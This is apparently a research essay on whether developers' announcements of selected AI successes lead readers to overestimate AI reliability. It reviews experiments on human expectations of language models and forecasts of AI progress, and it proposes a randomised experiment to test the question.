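A viewer who can't tell how many clips a filmmaker discarded may overestimate the success rate, underestimate it or guess about right. Searches of recent preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned people to see either an AI system's selected successes or its success rate and then compared their expectations. Such an experiment may exist in a journal or a registry of planned trials.

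Economists have measured what loot-box buyers expect after seeing rare wins or censored odds. There is no comparable evidence on the success rates readers expect after seeing AI announcements, which leaves a gap in the comparison with lotteries. The existing evidence covers related questions, such as what people conclude from a single AI answer, how accurate they think a system is, and how well they forecast AI progress.

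### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one question to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects from law to logic puzzles.

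For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. So Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used it to choose more informative ones. BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). If readers of announcements react similarly, a developer that leaves out failures removes the evidence most likely to change their estimates.

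Vafa and colleagues also compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model whenever they think it more than 50% likely to be right, and worst for users who require 99% confidence. They conclude that larger models can cause false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this is thin. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. It was 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. People apparently gave both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with a difference of one or two percentage points between the models. These expectations were also BERT's predictions of what people would think. The participants had judged unnamed models, and their pay did not depend on their accuracy.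 Nobody had picked the answers to make a model look good, so the study doesn't show whether people allow for failures that were left out.

### Expecting AI to struggle where people do

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It solved 82% of them, and did about equally well on problems that people find easy and those they find hard. Then 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, earning up to 10 cents per estimate depending on accuracy.

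Participants' average estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success was 80%, which was almost exactly right, but they overestimated its chance on the problems that people find easiest (about 90%) and underestimated it on the hardest (about 65%). The true figure was around 80% for both. They were also overconfident about many individual problems. In 43% of the estimates they put the chance of success at 100%, so the other estimates must have averaged about 65%.

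People assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI, a pattern Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. It also led participants to raise their estimate for another problem more after the AI succeeded on a hard problem than on an easy one, and to lower it more after the AI failed on an easy problem than on a hard one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, an earlier study from 2023, similarly found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

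In these tests, ChatGPT's success on problems that people find hard was not strong evidence that it would succeed on easier ones. AI announcements often feature successes on hard problems. A reader who assumes that AI finds the same tasks hard as people do would take the proof of a famous conjecture as strong evidence that the system can be trusted with routine work. The version of ChatGPT tested dates from August 2023 and is obsolete, so people may misjudge current versions by a different amount. Before making their estimates, all the participants judging ChatGPT watched short clips of it writing a cover letter, explaining wormholes and attempting a logic puzzle. These clips may have raised their expectations, but the experiment had no group that didn't watch them.

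A field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux shows the effect of selected failures. The 905 participants, all current or expectant parents, saw conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot for parenting advice, had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some parents saw mistakes that a person might make, while others saw stranger ones. It would be strange, for example, to answer a question about car seats with advice about baby food.

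Parents' belief in the chatbot's performance fell in both groups, but it fell 80% more among those who saw the strange mistakes. In that group, 39% then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Yet parents had rated a large majority of the chatbot's answers as highly useful. The study showed parents selected mistakes rather than selected successes, but its results suggest that people don't fully allow for selection when they judge an AI system. A direct test would need a third group that saw a representative set of answers.

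### Why trust is a poor substitute for a prediction

Much of the research on attitudes to AI measures trust rather than expected accuracy, though the two are often correlated. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examines what happens when ordinary users learn about a model's limitations. Participants rated their trust in fifteen predictions and estimated how accurate each was. Their estimates averaged 72% and had a correlation of 0.87 with trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) treats users' accuracy estimates as an indirect measure of their trust.

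But people also use systems they don't trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a student who called AI "terrible at math" relied on it anyway, and another said it was the only help available at two in the morning. Heavy use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its users expect a high success rate.

Other studies examine how people respond when they learn how good a system is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an AI adviser helped participants detect lies, and the researchers varied whether they disclosed its quality. At the end, participants could earn $1.50 by correctly stating how many of the adviser's guesses had been right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, cites a study of how a system's stated accuracy affects people's reliance on it. These studies test how people respond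 to an honestly reported success rate, which is half of the missing experiment.

First impressions may also affect how often users expect AI to succeed. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites several studies of first impressions, including one that found anchoring bias, a tendency to hold on to an initial judgement, in how users rely on AI systems. Many people first hear of a new model through its announcement. If they anchor on the successes it reports, they may later dismiss their own failed attempts as bad luck.

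### Forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress have been too low, whereas they should have been too high if announcements made people too optimistic about AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from 2022 with what happened. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). For four AI results that later occurred, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. One was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

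All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than four separate ones. The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

Forecasts in a later survey were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how accurately 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

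| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |

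These forecasters were mostly AI enthusiasts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so their forecasts were probably higher than most people's. Some thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, for fear of scrutiny. Epoch AI suggests that this was one reason their Cybench forecasts were too low. Readers who allow for selective reporting can therefore still misjudge its direction or size.

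Forecasts made in 2026 also fell behind. In a survey from April and May, forecasters predicted the longest "time horizon" any AI model would reach by the end of the year. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes this as the length of task at which a model should succeed at a chosen rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert.

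The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of the task length AI could handle at an 80% success rate: 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for December.

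Results in mathematics were more surprising. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, experts and superforecasters both give about a 20% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. The forecasting question is still formally open because it requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept a solution, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. Some forecasters may have given a low probability because of that requirement.

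On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters had expected a solution in 2035 just a week earlier.

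Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, predicted very fast progress. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

### How people can underestimate progress and overestimate reliability

People can make low forecasts of AI progress and still overestimate AI reliability, because progress and reliability are different things. The Olympiad forecast was about whether any AI system would reach gold, so one success was enough. A customer wants to know how often one particular system will complete an ordinary task on a single attempt.

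Suppose a developer tries 100 open problems, and its system has a 1% chance of solving each. The chance of at least one solution is about 63%, so a forecaster who put that chance at 10% would be much too pessimistic. If the developer then announces its one solution and a reader expects the system to solve half of all similar problems, the reader's estimate is 50 times too high. The same person could make both mistakes by ignoring the number of attempts, both when forecasting and when reading the announcement.

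Human projection could also cause both. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants underestimated ChatGPT on problems that people find hard and overestimated it on problems that people find easy. Forecasting questions tend to be about tasks that are very hard for people, such as Olympiad problems, while users mostly care about ordinary work. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who forecast 40% for the Millennium problems, said one possible source of error was that problems that seem extremely hard to a person might be relatively easy for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux did not study forecasters, so this explanation is a conjecture.

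News coverage may strengthen the projection. Euronews' headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), credits AI with the Riemann proof, while Williams's credits an Anthropic mathematician. A reader who saw only the Euronews headline might expect Claude to do such work alone.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. If so, people who judge usefulness from impressive results will expect too much. The revenue figures count against this view, because customers spent nearly twice what even the enthusiasts had forecast. But revenue is indirect evidence of reliability, since customers can pay for a system that often fails if they can recognise its successes.

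### Differences from a lottery

Users can try many AI systems for little or no money, which should improve their estimates of success rates, but a few tries don't reveal much. If a system succeeds 20% of the time, five tries produce no success for about a third of users and at least two successes for about a quarter. The first group might conclude that the system never works, and the second that it works at least 40% of the time. People who give up after early failures never discover that they were unlucky, so they can remain too pessimistic. Trials are also least practical where successes are rarest, as with open mathematical problems, where one attempt can cost hundreds of dollars.

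Dreyfuss and Raux measured what people believe after many tries. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either ChatGPT or a human and learned whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the problems that people find easy and 23% of the hard ones, while ChatGPT solved 66% of both. When ChatGPT had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, and only 55% made the best choice, which was the human for easy problems and ChatGPT for hard ones. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15% chose it for both kinds and 73% made the best choice. Many people therefore still had the wrong idea about when ChatGPT was better after 60 rounds. Because everyone had the same number of rounds, the experiment doesn't show how much the practice had helped.

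Independent testers publish success rates for AI, which should also reduce the error, provided that readers notice which rate a headline uses. In tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post, METR's time horizon for GPT-5 is 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR calculates the horizon for any success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the horizon at 50% and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two published figures imply a horizon of about nine minutes at 90%. This is an approximation, partly because METR corrected an error in its fitting method in March 2026. Still, a manager who read that GPT-5 "can do" two-hour tasks and assigned it some would see about half of them fail. None of the experiments above tested whether readers take the success rate into account.

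Many readers of AI announcements are experts, but expertise helped little in experiments on selection neglect. Experts do differ from other groups in their forecasts of AI progress. In the 2022 forecasts, experts were less surprised by AI progress than superforecasters were, and in 2026 the public expected slower progress than either group. The median forecast for when a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. These forecasting studies did not ask experts to estimate a system's success rate after reading about its best results.

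AI systems also improve after an announcement, sometimes very quickly, whereas the odds of a lottery stay the same. An estimate that is too high today may be right for next year's model, and a person who remembers last year's failures may expect too little. When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours. METR's figure for the Mythos preview, published 18 days later, was twice that. Improvement should therefore reduce overestimates over time and increase underestimates. The forecasts fit this pattern, but none of these studies followed the same readers from an announcement to a later model. Later improvement also doesn't help customers who pay for today's system, since they get its current success rate.

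### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could test the missing link with one AI system and a large set of similar tasks, such as small programming jobs that a test suite can check. They would randomly set aside half of the tasks for participants to make predictions about, then run the system ten times on each of the other tasks and record every result. For example, 20% of single attempts might succeed, and the system might solve 50% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. The researchers would then show each participant one of six descriptions, chosen at random.

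| Group | What participants see | What a careful reader could conclude about single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A description of the system and the tasks | Nothing new |
| Success rate | 20% of attempts succeeded | About 20% succeed |
| Best-of-ten score with n | It solved 50% of tasks within ten attempts each | Between 7% and 50% succeed |
| Best-of-ten score without n | It solved 50% of tasks | At most 50% succeed |
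| Highlighted successes with the rate | Five successful attempts, and the 20% | About 20% succeed |
| Highlighted successes without the rate | Five successful attempts | It sometimes succeeds |

All participants would then see some of the new tasks and predict how many of 100 single attempts at similar tasks will succeed. The researchers would then make those attempts, publish every outcome and pay participants according to the accuracy of their predictions. The question has to be about future attempts because asking about past ones tests participants' memory as well as their judgement. The experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), for example, asked participants how often an AI assistant had correctly judged whether people were over 21.

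Paying participants for accuracy is practical. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) paid participants 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an AI system's answer was right. If researchers also ask what participants would pay for an attempt, the order of the questions matters. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* asked about beliefs last because people may adjust their later choices to match a belief they have already stated. Randomizing the order would show whether this happens.

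The comparison with lottery wins would hold if participants who saw only highlighted successes predicted clearly more than 20 successes, and more than the control group. If the control group predicted 60 and the highlighted successes made no difference, the error would come from what participants already believed. If participants who saw only successes predicted about 20, they would have allowed for the selective reporting.

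Comparing the two groups with best-of-ten scores would test a common remedy, telling readers the number of attempts. If both groups made the same predictions, this would not be enough, and developers would also need to publish the single-attempt rate. For the group that knows the number of attempts, the fairest measure of error is the share of predictions below 7% or above 50%.

The experiment would need about 70 people per group to detect a 12-point effect, like that of censored odds in the first loot-box experiment, and about 1,000 per group to detect a 3-point effect, like that of the highlighted sample. Those sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of statistical significance, if individual predictions typically differ from their group's average by about 25 percentage points.

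The same design could test whether the differences between AI systems and lotteries affect people's predictions. Some participants could try the system five times before predicting, and the researchers could recruit software engineers as well as members of the public. Half of the participants could predict results for the developer's next model instead of the current one.

A second version should use tasks on which the system succeeds 90% of the time. Selective reporting can inflate the apparent success rate on those tasks by a factor of at most about 1.1, and people who expect too little of AI might make better predictions after seeing its selected successes.
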